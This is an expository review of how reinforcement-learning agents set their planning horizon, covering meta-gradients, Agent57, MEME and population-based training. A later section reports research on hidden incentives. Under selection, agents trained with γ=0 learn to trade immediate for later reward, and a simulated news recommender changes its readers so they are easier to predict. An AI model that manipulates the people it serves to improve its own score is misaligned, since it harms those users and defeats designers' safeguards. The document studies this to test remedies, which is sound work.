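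Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 point at every step, γ is 0.95 and γ′ is 0.99. The agent values the next state at 20 points, but under γ′ that state has a value of 100. A criterion that bootstraps from the agent's value after one step gives 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 instead of 100. It therefore puts little weight on rewards beyond the agent's horizon, even though it is used to judge whether that horizon is too short.

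Collecting more real rewards before bootstrapping reduces the problem, but typical rollouts are too short to remove it. IMPALA used 20-step rollouts on Atari, and at γ′ = 0.99 the value estimate at the end of a rollout still has a weight of 0.82.

Bonnet and colleagues tested this on the Discounting Chain, a small task in which the best choice depends on how far ahead the agent looks. They started γ at 0.95, too low for the task, to make the effect visible, and supplied exact values so that only the mismatch between discount factors could cause a failure. Over ten runs, the standard method could not raise γ and settled on a myopic policy. They then gave the network a second set of value estimates, always computed under γ′, to use in the criterion. With this change, γ rose and the agents solved the task.

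In *Snake*, where the agent must plan ahead to avoid running into its own body, γ started at 0.8. The standard method recovered in this game, and both versions eventually reached the maximum score, but γ rose faster with the second set of estimates. The mismatch therefore does not always prevent recovery. Even so, a low final γ is weak evidence that a short horizon suits the task unless the researchers have ruled this error out.

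(Criteria that reward accurate prediction instead of high returns can push γ down for a different reason, because a short future is easier to predict.)

### Judging a setting too soon

A meta-gradient has two horizons. γ′ determines how far ahead in the game rewards count toward the criterion, and the number of updates between a change in γ and the test determines how far ahead in training the effect of that change is measured. With μ = 0, that number is one, which makes the selection of γ extremely greedy. Even if γ′ is 1, the method favors a γ that improves the policy more at the next update over one that leads to a better policy after 10,000 updates.

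*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analysed the problem for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to a network's weights. The paper used a simple model of training in which the loss forms a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, and each measurement of the slope is noisy. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the steep sides, and lowering it stops the bouncing but slows progress along the floor.

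Suppose the floor is 100 times flatter than the sides. At a learning rate of 1, the weights cover 63% of the distance along the floor in 100 updates, but they keep bouncing at full strength. At 0.1, the variance of the bouncing falls to about 5% of that level within a few dozen updates, but the weights cover only 10% of the distance in 100 updates. A rate of 0.1 may therefore do better in a test after a few updates, while starting at 1 and lowering the rate later would do better in a test after thousands.

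Wu and colleagues proved that choosing the best learning rate for each update is also best in the long run if the valley has the same curvature and noise in every direction. They noted that the same is true if there is no noise. Training a neural network meets neither condition. In their experiments on standard datasets, automatic methods chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, even when they looked 100 updates ahead. They did far worse than a fixed rate chosen by hand, and sometimes training almost stopped.

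These experiments did not involve γ, but γ has a similar structure. A higher γ adds noise to the return immediately, while its benefit arrives only after the agent has learned the value of more distant states. A test after one update should therefore favour a γ that is too low. This is uncertain because the noise affects the average meta-gradient less directly than it affects the loss in the valley. The bias was also too weak to stop the main γ of STACX from doubling its horizon. The experiments that did tune γ cannot isolate the bias, because a γ kept low by short-horizon bias would look the same as one kept low by noisy rewards.

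According to the survey *Meta-Policy Gradients*, calculating the meta-gradient through more updates reduces the bias that comes from using only a few, but it makes the meta-gradient noisier and requires much more memory.

### Borrowing a target from later in training

In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that takes more updates into account without differentiating through them. The agent first makes a few updates, K in total, under the current settings. A copy of the agent then makes several more, the last of which follows the outer criterion, and the copy's final policy becomes the target. The method then adjusts the settings so that the K updates would have brought the agent closer to that target.

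Suppose an agent waits for a larger reward 30% of the time after one update and 60% of the time after ten. A standard meta-gradient measures only whether the first update improved the agent's estimated return. The bootstrapped method moves γ towards values that would have brought the agent closer to 60% in one update. It holds the 60% policy fixed, so it doesn't differentiate through the other nine updates. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the effect as encouraging the agent to reach the target policy in fewer updates.

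A standard criterion has the same uneven curvature as the agent's own learning problem, so the meta-gradient can be very large in some directions and tiny in others. Measuring the distance between policies also addresses this problem, because Flennerhag and colleagues can choose a distance with more even curvature. They also used the method to tune how often an agent explores at random.

Nearly all the extra updates that produce the target run under the current γ, so if that γ is too low, the copy may only become better at collecting quick rewards. The final update should correct this, but only if the outer criterion gives distant rewards proper weight. On the Discounting Chain, Bonnet and colleagues found that the bootstrapped method failed as the standard one did, and that the second set of value estimates fixed both. They also note that the leading bootstrapped agent still scored below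 humans in *Bowling*, *Solaris* and *Skiing*, three Atari games in which rewards arrive long after the actions that earn them.

### Learning the whole rule

Meta-gradients can tune much more than γ. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the formula for the return with a neural network. In their method, FRODO, the network processes a stretch of play backwards and outputs a number G. The agent moves its value estimates towards G and uses it to judge its actions. After every five updates, a meta-gradient adjusts the network so that its targets lead to better play.

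An experiment with a small game called *Catch* shows that such a rule can learn to account for rewards beyond the data it receives. The agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet and gets its only reward when the pellet lands. FRODO's learning rule received just three steps at a time, while the outer criterion used the return of the whole game. The agent learned to catch every pellet, which is impossible when looking only three steps ahead. The rule had learned to bootstrap, so information about the final reward could travel back through the agent's predictions.

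On Atari, FRODO ran for 16 billion frames per game, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments. It learned slowly at first and eventually overtook the median score of an ordinary IMPALA agent. It did not dispense with γ, however. The network received a discount factor along with each reward, and the criterion that judged it used an ordinary discounted return. In addition, the researchers gave the network an incentive to produce targets that satisfy

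Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

which is the rule that any discounted return obeys. A moderate incentive greatly improved learning on eight test games. With no incentive, performance dropped and became less stable, and with one ten times stronger, it also dropped. Researchers thus removed γ from the formula and brought some of its effect back by other means. Even so, the learned targets differed substantially from the usual return in every one of the eight games except *Pong*.

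FRODO learns a new rule for each agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a single rule, Learned Policy Gradient, that was learned from many agents and then given to new ones. This rule also determines what the agent should predict, and it developed its own substitute for value estimates and its own form of bootstrapping. Although trained only on toy problems, it could train agents to play Atari games at a respectable level. It too takes γ as an input.

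*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) extended the approach to a much larger scale with a method called DiscoRL. A shared network sets the targets for the policies and predictions of a large population of agents, each learning in its own environment. A meta-gradient updates the shared network to improve the agents' performance. One version learned from 57 Atari games and another from 103 environments. The resulting learning rules matched or beat human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used in the discovery.

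### What a horizon means without γ

In an ordinary return, γ alone sets how the weight of a reward fades with delay. A learned rule need not have a discount factor. Researchers could still measure its horizon by slightly changing a reward k steps ahead and recording how far the agent's target moves. If the effect faded unevenly with delay, differed between states or changed as the agent improved, the rule would have no exact counterpart to the horizon 1/(1−γ).

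The horizon would also depend partly on the agent's predictions. FRODO's network processed 30 steps at a time on Atari, about two seconds of play, so later rewards could affect the target only through a prediction. DiscoRL's agents make predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions capture upcoming events on moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness. A rule could therefore produce far-sighted agents even if it used only a few rewards directly, provided that it trained them to predict the right things.

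The experience used to discover a rule limits the horizon the rule can learn. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) followed DiscoRL's procedure but replaced the human-designed games with 16 games generated by random neural networks. Each episode lasted exactly 128 steps, with a reward at every step. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with the untrained rule in all 26 games tested, but a standard DQN agent still scored higher in most of them.

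In *Acrobot*, one of the tests, a jointed pendulum must build up momentum to reach its goal, and the agent loses a point at every step until it does. Agents trained with Gaspard's rule almost never succeeded after 500,000 steps. After 4 million, four out of five had learned to reach the goal, and the average score was −227, compared with −97 for agents trained with the DiscoRL rule from 103 environments. Gaspard suggests that short episodes with frequent rewards may provide few examples in which an agent has to look far ahead. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the DiscoRL rule also had far more training.

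## Agent57 and the choice among ready-made horizons, 2020 to 2022

A meta-gradient adjusts a single γ in small steps. Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2020, instead has 32 policies with fixed discount factors, and a bandit algorithm chooses which one to use in each episode. The bandit chooses by undiscounted game score, so its criterion has no reference discount like the one that biases γ in the Atari meta-gradients. In five of the six games for which the paper describes the bandit's choices, it came to favour high discount factors. The sixth is harder to interpret because Agent57 always pairs a low γ with a larger reward for exploring.

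### Thirty-two policies in one agent

Some Atari games give no reward for hundreds of actions, so an agent that learns only from the score may learn nothing. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a curiosity reward, which the agent generates itself. This reward is about 1/√n on the nth visit to similar situations within an episode, so a fourth visit earns half as much as a first. A multiplier between 1 and 5 raises the reward for situations that have been rare throughout training.

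Agent57 uses the same curiosity reward. Policy number j learns from

reward = game reward + βⱼ × curiosity reward

and discounts later rewards by γⱼ. Across the 32 policies, βⱼ rises from 0 to 0.3 while γⱼ falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. The policy with no curiosity reward has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes of play. The most curious policy has a horizon of 100 steps, or 7 seconds.

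Agent57 gives the longest horizons to the policies that pursue the game score, because game rewards can be rare and late and the aim is a high undiscounted score. Curiosity rewards arrive at almost every step and stay within a narrow range, so a lower γ is enough for the policies that pursue them. The Never Give Up agent used the same pairing over a narrower range of γ, from 0.997 to 0.99, and picked among its policies uniformly at random. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that much of its play was therefore exploration, even after it had explored everything relevant in a game.

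All 32 policies share the same two neural networks, which take the policy's number as an input. One network estimates future game rewards and the other estimates future curiosity rewards. The agent adds the two estimates, with weight βⱼ on the second, before it chooses an action. Each policy keeps its γ throughout training, so its value estimates are always learned for that γ. The agent can therefore switch from 0.99 to 0.9999 between episodes with immediate effect, whereas an agent in population-based training has to correct its inherited value estimates after γ changes.

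### How the bandit picks

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines and treat each option as a machine with an unknown payout. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) had used a bandit to adjust settings that control an agent's behaviour, such as how randomly it acts, but not γ. They judged each setting by an estimate of how much the agent was learning. In Agent57, each "machine" is a pair of βⱼ and γⱼ, and the payout is the points scored in the episode.

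Agent57 plays 256 copies of a game in parallel. Each copy has its own bandit, because each also takes random actions at a different rate, which could change which policy does best. After trying every policy once, the bandit does one of two things at the start of each episode. With probability 0.5, it picks any of the 32 policies at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the largest value of

mⱼ + √(1/Nⱼ)

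where Nⱼ is the number of episodes that policy j has played among the last 160, and mⱼ is its average score in those episodes. (The paper's table of settings gives 90 episodes instead of 160.) The square root is a bonus for policies with few recent trials. The 160 episodes form a sliding window: the agent keeps learning, so older scores no longer show how well a policy plays.

This invented example has two policies, with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, and a window of four episodes. The two middle columns give each policy's average plus bonus just before each choice.

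| Episode | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.99 (first trial) | 10 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.9999 (first trial) | 2 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.71 | 3.00 | 0.9999 (random pick) | 14 |
| 5 | 10.71 | 8.71 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 6 | 10.71 | 8.71 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 7 | 10.58 | 15.00 | 0.9999 | |

The far-sighted policy starts badly and improves while the other policy is playing. A random pick in episode 4 reveals the improvement, but the early score of 2 still keeps its average low. By episode 7 that score has left the window, and the bandit switches to γ = 0.9999. Without a window, the average for γ = 0.9999 would still be 8 and the bandit would stay with γ = 0.99.

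In many Atari games scores run into the thousands, so a bonus of at most 1 has little effect under the published rule, and nearly all exploration comes from the random picks. About 80 random picks per window, spread over 32 policies, give each policy two or three trials. Averages over so few episodes are unreliable, so a single bandit must often favour a policy that was merely lucky.

The random picks also protect policies that improve late. Every policy plays at least one episode in 64 on average, however low its scores. Population-based training would replace such a slow learner, but Agent57 keeps training it and can choose it more often later. The protection is partial because each episode trains only the policy that played it, so a policy that the bandit picks less often learns more slowly.

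### Which horizons won

Agent57 measures its scores with a separate player that has its own bandit. This bandit has a window of 3,600 episodes and picks at random only 1% of the time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues plotted which pair of β and γ this bandit ranked highest as training went on.

In *Skiing*, a high γ took over soon after the agent began to learn. In *Hero*, a low γ with strong curiosity was generally ahead throughout. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, policies with a low γ and strong curiosity led at first and were then overtaken by policies with a higher γ and less curiosity. The researchers had expected this order. Schedules set by hand also raise γ over time, but here nobody fixed the pace or the end point. The researchers describe no game that moved from a long horizon to a short one, but they chose these games as illustrations and do not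 summarise the other 51.

*Skiing* shows why a game may need a very long horizon. The player has to pass through all the gates on a slope as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds. The only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to the time taken. An agent with a short horizon gives little weight to that penalty, and discounting can even reverse the goal, because a later penalty counts for less. Suppose the final penalty is 4 points per step taken. At γ = 0.997, a run of 1,000 steps has a discounted return of −198 and a run of 2,000 steps has −20, so the slower run looks better. At γ = 0.9999, the returns are −3,619 and −6,550, so the faster run looks better.

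The real scores fit this account. Never Give Up, whose highest γ was 0.997, scored −24,271 in *Skiing*, worse than random play. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the bandit to that agent, its score rose to −4,052, better than the human score of −4,337.

### What the choice of γ adds

Agent57 differs from earlier agents in several ways, so its scores don't isolate the effect of choosing γ. A better test uses R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent that learns from a large store of past play and has no curiosity reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues first replaced R2D2's formula for the return with one called Retrace, which Agent57 also uses. Then they gave this agent several policies with different discount factors and a bandit to choose among them.

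| Measure over 57 games | R2D2 (Retrace) | R2D2 (bandit) | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human-normalised score | 1,457.63% | 2,357.92% | 1,933.49% |
| Capped mean | 94.20% | 96.93% | 100.00% |
| Games above the human score | 52 | 54 | 57 |

The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%, so it measures how far below 100% an agent falls in the games it plays badly. The bandit raised the median by 62%. Part of that gain made up for a loss, since the original R2D2, which used a different formula for the return, had a median of 1,935.86%.

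The two games in which the bandit raised R2D2 above the human score are *Skiing* and *Solaris*, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had singled out for their late rewards. *Skiing* rose from −14,576 to −3,851 and *Solaris* from 6,566 to 67,306. The three games still below the human score, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, are hard mainly because the rewards are difficult to find. Choosing among horizons does little to help with that, and Agent57 needed its curiosity reward to pass the human score in all three. The curiosity reward hurt performance elsewhere, since Agent57's median score is lower than that of R2D2 with a bandit.

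The effect of a selected horizon on behaviour is clearest in *James Bond*. R2D2 (Retrace) learned to clear the game and finished with about 30,000 points. With the bandit, the agent learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting points, reaching about 140,000. The bandit had selected policies with very high discount factors, and the agent received no curiosity reward.

The bandit version also trains several policies jointly, and that alone may improve an agent. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* tested this on 19 Atari games with Rainbow, another agent that learns action values. One version learned values for many discount factors and chose actions using a weighted combination of them, and it beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 games. A second version learned the same values but chose actions using only those for one fixed γ, as Rainbow does. The two versions did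 not differ significantly in performance, so the gain seems to have come from learning values for many horizons rather than from using them all to choose actions.

Joint training could therefore account for some of the rise in R2D2's median. It is a less convincing explanation for *Skiing*, where a long horizon alone brought most of the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers could train R2D2 on all the discount factors but choose among them at random instead of with the bandit, or compare the bandit with the best fixed γ for each game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report neither comparison.

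### The price of a long horizon

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested R2D2 with γ = 0.9999 everywhere, which would be the simplest way to get the benefits of the long-horizon policies. Across the full set of games, they found that this made learning very unstable and lowered final performance. They state that it beat humans in *Skiing*, although the average in their table, −4,596, is slightly below the human score.

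They give scores for only ten hard games, where the damage is less obvious. Compared with R2D2 (Retrace) at its usual setting, the high γ lowered the score in *Private Eye* from 34,601 to 22,480 and in *Venture* from 2,013 to 1,775, but raised it in *Solaris* from 6,566 to 14,815. The results for *Private Eye* and *Solaris* varied widely between runs. The evidence for instability therefore comes mainly from the researchers' account of the other games, though it is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that a fixed γ of 0.999 did worse than 0.99.

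*Solaris* also shows that a higher γ is not always the best way to learn from late rewards. R2D2 normally sends error signals back through 80 steps of play at a time. Doubling this to 160 steps raised its *Solaris* score to 52,501, a much larger gain than the high γ gave.

A long horizon slows learning because it makes returns noisier. If every reward has independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1−γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.9999. An agent that learned from complete returns would need about 100 times as many samples at γ = 0.9999 as at γ = 0.99 to detect that one action earns a point more than another.

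Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames. *Skiing* came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high variance of returns under the high γ that the game requires. The bandit limits this slow learning to games that benefit from a long horizon.

### When a low γ means more exploration

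Agent57's bandit chooses the discount factor γ and the strength of the curiosity reward as a pair. Several of the 32 policies combine almost no curiosity with discount factors between 0.997 and 0.9999, so the bandit can choose γ almost freely within that range. But γ = 0.99 is available only with the strongest curiosity reward. If exploration helps in a game, the bandit will select a low γ even if a longer horizon with the same curiosity would have been better.

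*Hero* looks like such a case. Agent57 scored 114,736 there, favoring low γ and strong curiosity. R2D2 with a bandit could choose its horizon but had no curiosity reward, and it scored 49,340, slightly below the 54,968 of R2D2 (Retrace) with a fixed γ. A short horizon alone evidently did not account for the difference. Agent57's scores varied greatly between runs, but the comparison suggests that the bandit was selecting for exploration and that the low γ was a side effect.

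The same doubt applies to the four games where γ moved from low to high. Exploration is more useful to an agent at the start of training than at the end, so the bandit might have made this shift even if γ had no effect on the score. *James Bond* is an exception, at least for its final horizon, because R2D2 with a bandit also chose a very high γ there without any curiosity reward.

Later experiments have removed the curiosity reward, but only in small tasks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* trained a gate, a small network that weights ready-made discount factors, on three grid-world tasks in turn. The best horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items and about 128 steps for reaching a large reward before it disappeared. The gate usually found the right range in the first task, but in the last it favoured unsuitable discount factors in five of the nine runs described.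 Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, also mix ready-made horizons state by state. On the mountain-car problem, the mixture's average γ rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training. Their formula gives more weight to long horizons whenever one action clearly looks best, so the rise follows from the formula and is not evidence that selection favours long horizons.

### A faster successor

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Agent57 to learn from much less play. Their agent, MEME, passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. It kept Agent57's family of paired β and γ values, and a bandit still chose among the pairs by undiscounted game score.

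MEME uses a different family of policies from Agent57. It has 16, with discount factors from 0.97 to 0.9997, so its horizons run from 33 steps to 3,333, or from 2 seconds to almost 4 minutes. Each horizon is about 36% longer than the one before it. The bandit can choose a shorter horizon than in Agent57, but the longest one is only a third as long.

A single bandit now serves all copies of the game, so it learns from every episode rather than one copy's share. It multiplies the weight of old scores by 0.999 after each new episode instead of dropping them at the edge of a window. MEME also trains every policy on every episode, with about half the weight on the policy that played. A far-sighted policy therefore keeps learning while a short-sighted one plays, which removes much of the disadvantage that policies that weren't chosen had in Agent57. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's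 settings made little difference and suggest that this shared training may be the reason, though they did not test it.

MEME trains policies with different horizons on the same data. Value estimates grow with the horizon, so errors in the long-horizon estimates could outweigh the others. To prevent this, MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size before learning from them.

Agent57 bootstraps from an older copy of its network, which it refreshes only every 1,500 updates, so information about a late reward takes a long time to reach the actions that led to it. MEME instead bootstraps from the current network and skips updates that would push an estimate too far from the older copy's. When Kapturowski and colleagues removed MEME's changes one at a time, removing this one hurt performance most.

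MEME's largest improvement over Agent57 was on *Skiing*, where it reached the human score 721 times faster. After 1 billion frames, MEME averaged −3,273, almost exactly the best possible score of −3,272, while Agent57 scored −25,261. Learning with a long horizon therefore did not require most of Agent57's 78 billion frames, although MEME's longest horizon is also shorter. Kapturowski and colleagues do not report which horizons their bandit chose, so it is unknown whether faster learning led it to choose longer ones.

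## When selection produces far-sighted behaviour in agents with a discount factor of zero, 2020

An outer loop can lead agents to act for later reward without changing γ, by favouring agents whose habits happen to bring reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained agents with γ = 0, which learn only from the next reward. When they added population-based training (PBT), many of these agents gave up immediate reward for later reward. A low γ therefore does not prove that an agent behaves myopically.

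The researchers were worried about cases such as a news service that scores its recommendation system on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. Changing readers raises the score only later, so designers might hope to prevent it by training the system on immediate results alone. The experiments tested whether that precaution still works when training includes an outer loop.

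### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and reduces the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore changes the discounted return by γ − 0.5, which is an increase if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should still defect.

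The agent receives no information about the game, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely the higher the return that followed it. Here the return is just the next reward. Because the agent draws each move independently of the last, its previous move is equally likely to have been cooperative whether it now defects or cooperates, and defecting earns 0.5 more on average. Defecting also lowers the reward one step later, but REINFORCE attributes that loss to the next move.

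This push towards defection can be slow. Krueger and colleagues started agents with learning rates between 0.01 and 1. An agent that starts out defecting 10% of the time and updates after every step takes about 27 steps on average to reach 50% at a learning rate of 1, and about 2,700 at 0.01.

### Why selection copies the cooperator

Because PBT copies weights as well as settings, it can spread a habit of cooperating. Suppose two agents have both just cooperated, and over the next four steps one keeps cooperating while the other defects.

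| Step | Cooperator's reward | Defector's reward | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The defector is ahead after one step, tied after two and behind from the third step on. If the program compares totals after four steps, it replaces the defector's weights with a copy of the cooperator's, so both agents then cooperate. Both still have γ = 0, and REINFORCE keeps pushing them towards defection until the next selection.

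In the experiments, PBT ranked agents by their reward on the last step of the interval, not by these totals, and it tuned only the learning rate. The cooperator in the example would still win, by 0 to −0.5, at any interval of two steps or more, because the reward on each step includes the effect of the previous move.

Even selection after every step can preserve cooperation. Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the program copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step the new defector earns 0.5 but the original one earns −0.5, so the program replaces the original with a copy of the new one. If the same rules run for a few more steps, both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, and the program replaces them one at a time with copies of cooperators. Defection dies out here because it benefits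 an agent only on the step when the agent switches to it.

### How often the agents cooperated

Agents almost never learned to cooperate without an outer loop, but they often did with PBT when the population was large and the interval was short. In the most favourable conditions, the average probability of cooperating came close to 1.

Large populations help because they are more likely to include cooperators that PBT can copy. Only about 1.4% of agents begin by defecting less than 10% of the time, given how Krueger and colleagues drew the starting policies. A population of 1,000 therefore has about 14 of them, while a population of 10 usually has none. Short PBT intervals also help because PBT can copy the cooperators before REINFORCE has changed them much.

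In the robot tasks that Doulazmi and colleagues used, frequent selection favoured quick gains instead. The two findings are compatible, because in the prisoner's dilemma the benefit of cooperating arrives only one step later. If it arrived 1,000 steps later and selection took place every 10 steps, a new cooperator would have to survive about 100 rounds of selection in which it looked worse than the defectors.

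Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations for the cooperation. PBT may evaluate agents over a longer period than the inner loop does. It may also exploit a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step and so earns more. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that had only the corresponding property.

For the longer time-scale, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the summed reward over the interval. Agents showed far-sighted behaviour only when the interval was longer than one step. With a one-step interval, the outer loop optimises the same immediate reward as the inner loop, so it adds no incentive to cooperate.

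The experiment on the correlation removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. This agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. It chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it came to cooperate most of the time, and this behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

The averages are misleading because the agent's moves come in streaks. During a streak of cooperation, a cooperative move usually earns 0. When the agent switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then mostly −0.5. Once the average for defection falls below the average for cooperation, the agent switches back. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. The researchers had set the agent's starting state to cooperation and given it one invented memory of defecting twice in a row. Without these changes, it always learned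 to defect.

An agent could also exploit the same correlation by reasoning. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if the agent assumes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, pressing implies that the predecessor pressed too, for a total of −9 in this episode, while refraining implies a total of 0. So it may refrain, even though it gives no weight to the next episode.

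Hidden incentives of this kind also arise in supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues had a program predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The best prediction for both is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step, while adding at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not make this trade-off, but those trained using PBT with a large population often did.

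### A simulated news service

The researchers then built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the system picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article increases interest in similar articles among readers of that type. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, so it has no discount factor.

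Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained under population-based training (PBT), and repeated the comparison 20 times. Every 10 steps, PBT replaced the networks that predicted least accurately with copies of those that predicted most accurately. It tuned no hyperparameters, so any effect came from selection on the weights.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site. Readers in the simulation change regardless of what the recommender does, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT had changed their readers more than the others had at accuracies above 60%, but less at accuracies below 60%.

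This evidence is weaker than that from the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation lowers the immediate reward and can only be worthwhile for its later effect. Choosing an article on the news site both helps with the current prediction and changes the reader, so part of the extra drift could be a side effect of the way PBT finds accurate networks. The results also depended on the simulation's settings. They held as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

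### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to another learner's copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in that time, and the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next.

When a cooperator and a defector trade places at every step, the cooperator always arrives where the defector has just been and earns −1. The defector always follows the cooperator and earns 0.5, so PBT now copies the defector.

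Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and the supervised predictions returned close to normal.

On the simulated news site, swapping did not noticeably slow or limit the changes in readers under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this setting because the copies develop different readerships, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other. A real news service would have to divide its readers into separate groups, but people in different groups might still share articles.

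### Rewards judged over a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, deliberately gave the outer loop a longer horizon. A neural network produced the rewards their agents learned from, and a meta-gradient adjusted this network to increase the lifetime return. This return is the real reward an agent collects across all its training episodes, starting with its first random moves.

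The agents themselves had γ = 0.9, a horizon of 10 steps, and their returns stopped at the end of each episode. The reward network received the agent's whole history as input, so it could carry information from one episode to the next. Differentiating through an entire lifetime would have involved thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only five and trained another network to estimate the remaining lifetime return. This reduces the bias towards quick results that affects other meta-gradient methods.

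In one grid world, each episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects or after 10 steps. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The agent does not know these values at the start, and they stay fixed for its lifetime of 50 episodes. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that considers only the current episode should choose C every time, for an expected total of 12.5. Trying A once and C once, then choosing the better one every time, has an expected total of about 19.2. The learned rewards led agents to follow nearly this strategy.

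In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the one the agent currently preferred became negative. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap. In a third environment, where agents had to search several rooms for a hidden goal, the learned rewards encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal and then to stop exploring.

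Zheng and colleagues also trained reward networks to maximise the return of a single episode. The lifetime criterion did better in three of the four environments. The single-episode criterion counts the point an agent loses by trying A, but not the improvement this information brings to every later episode. The lifetime criterion also had a limited horizon. At γ = 0.99, it covered ten or more episodes with the three objects but only one unsuccessful search of the rooms.

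The foresight came from the learned rewards rather than from any agent's weights. Rewards learned with one kind of agent also worked for Q-learning agents and for agents whose controls were reversed. As with the shaping rewards that Elfwing and colleagues evolved, γ is a poor measure of how far-sighted the resulting behaviour is.

People can also supply the foresight directly. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes agents that learn only from immediate or near-term rewards, which include an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. This is meant to let agents act for the long term in ways the overseer understands, without giving them an incentive to develop long-term strategies of their own.

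### From small policies to large networks

PBT can spread far-sighted weights, but it does not create them. In the mathematical model of PBT in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), the copied settings change at random but the copied weights do not, so far-sighted weights have to come from the random starting weights or from training. Such weights arise easily when the policy is a single number and the benefit arrives one step later. A large network is much less likely to find by chance a plan whose benefit arrives only after thousands of steps.

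Selection on weights can still have a strong effect in larger networks. Doulazmi and colleagues found that copying the best networks greatly improved the performance of simulated robots even when all settings stayed fixed. They did not test for foresight, so their results do not show whether selection would favour it in such networks.

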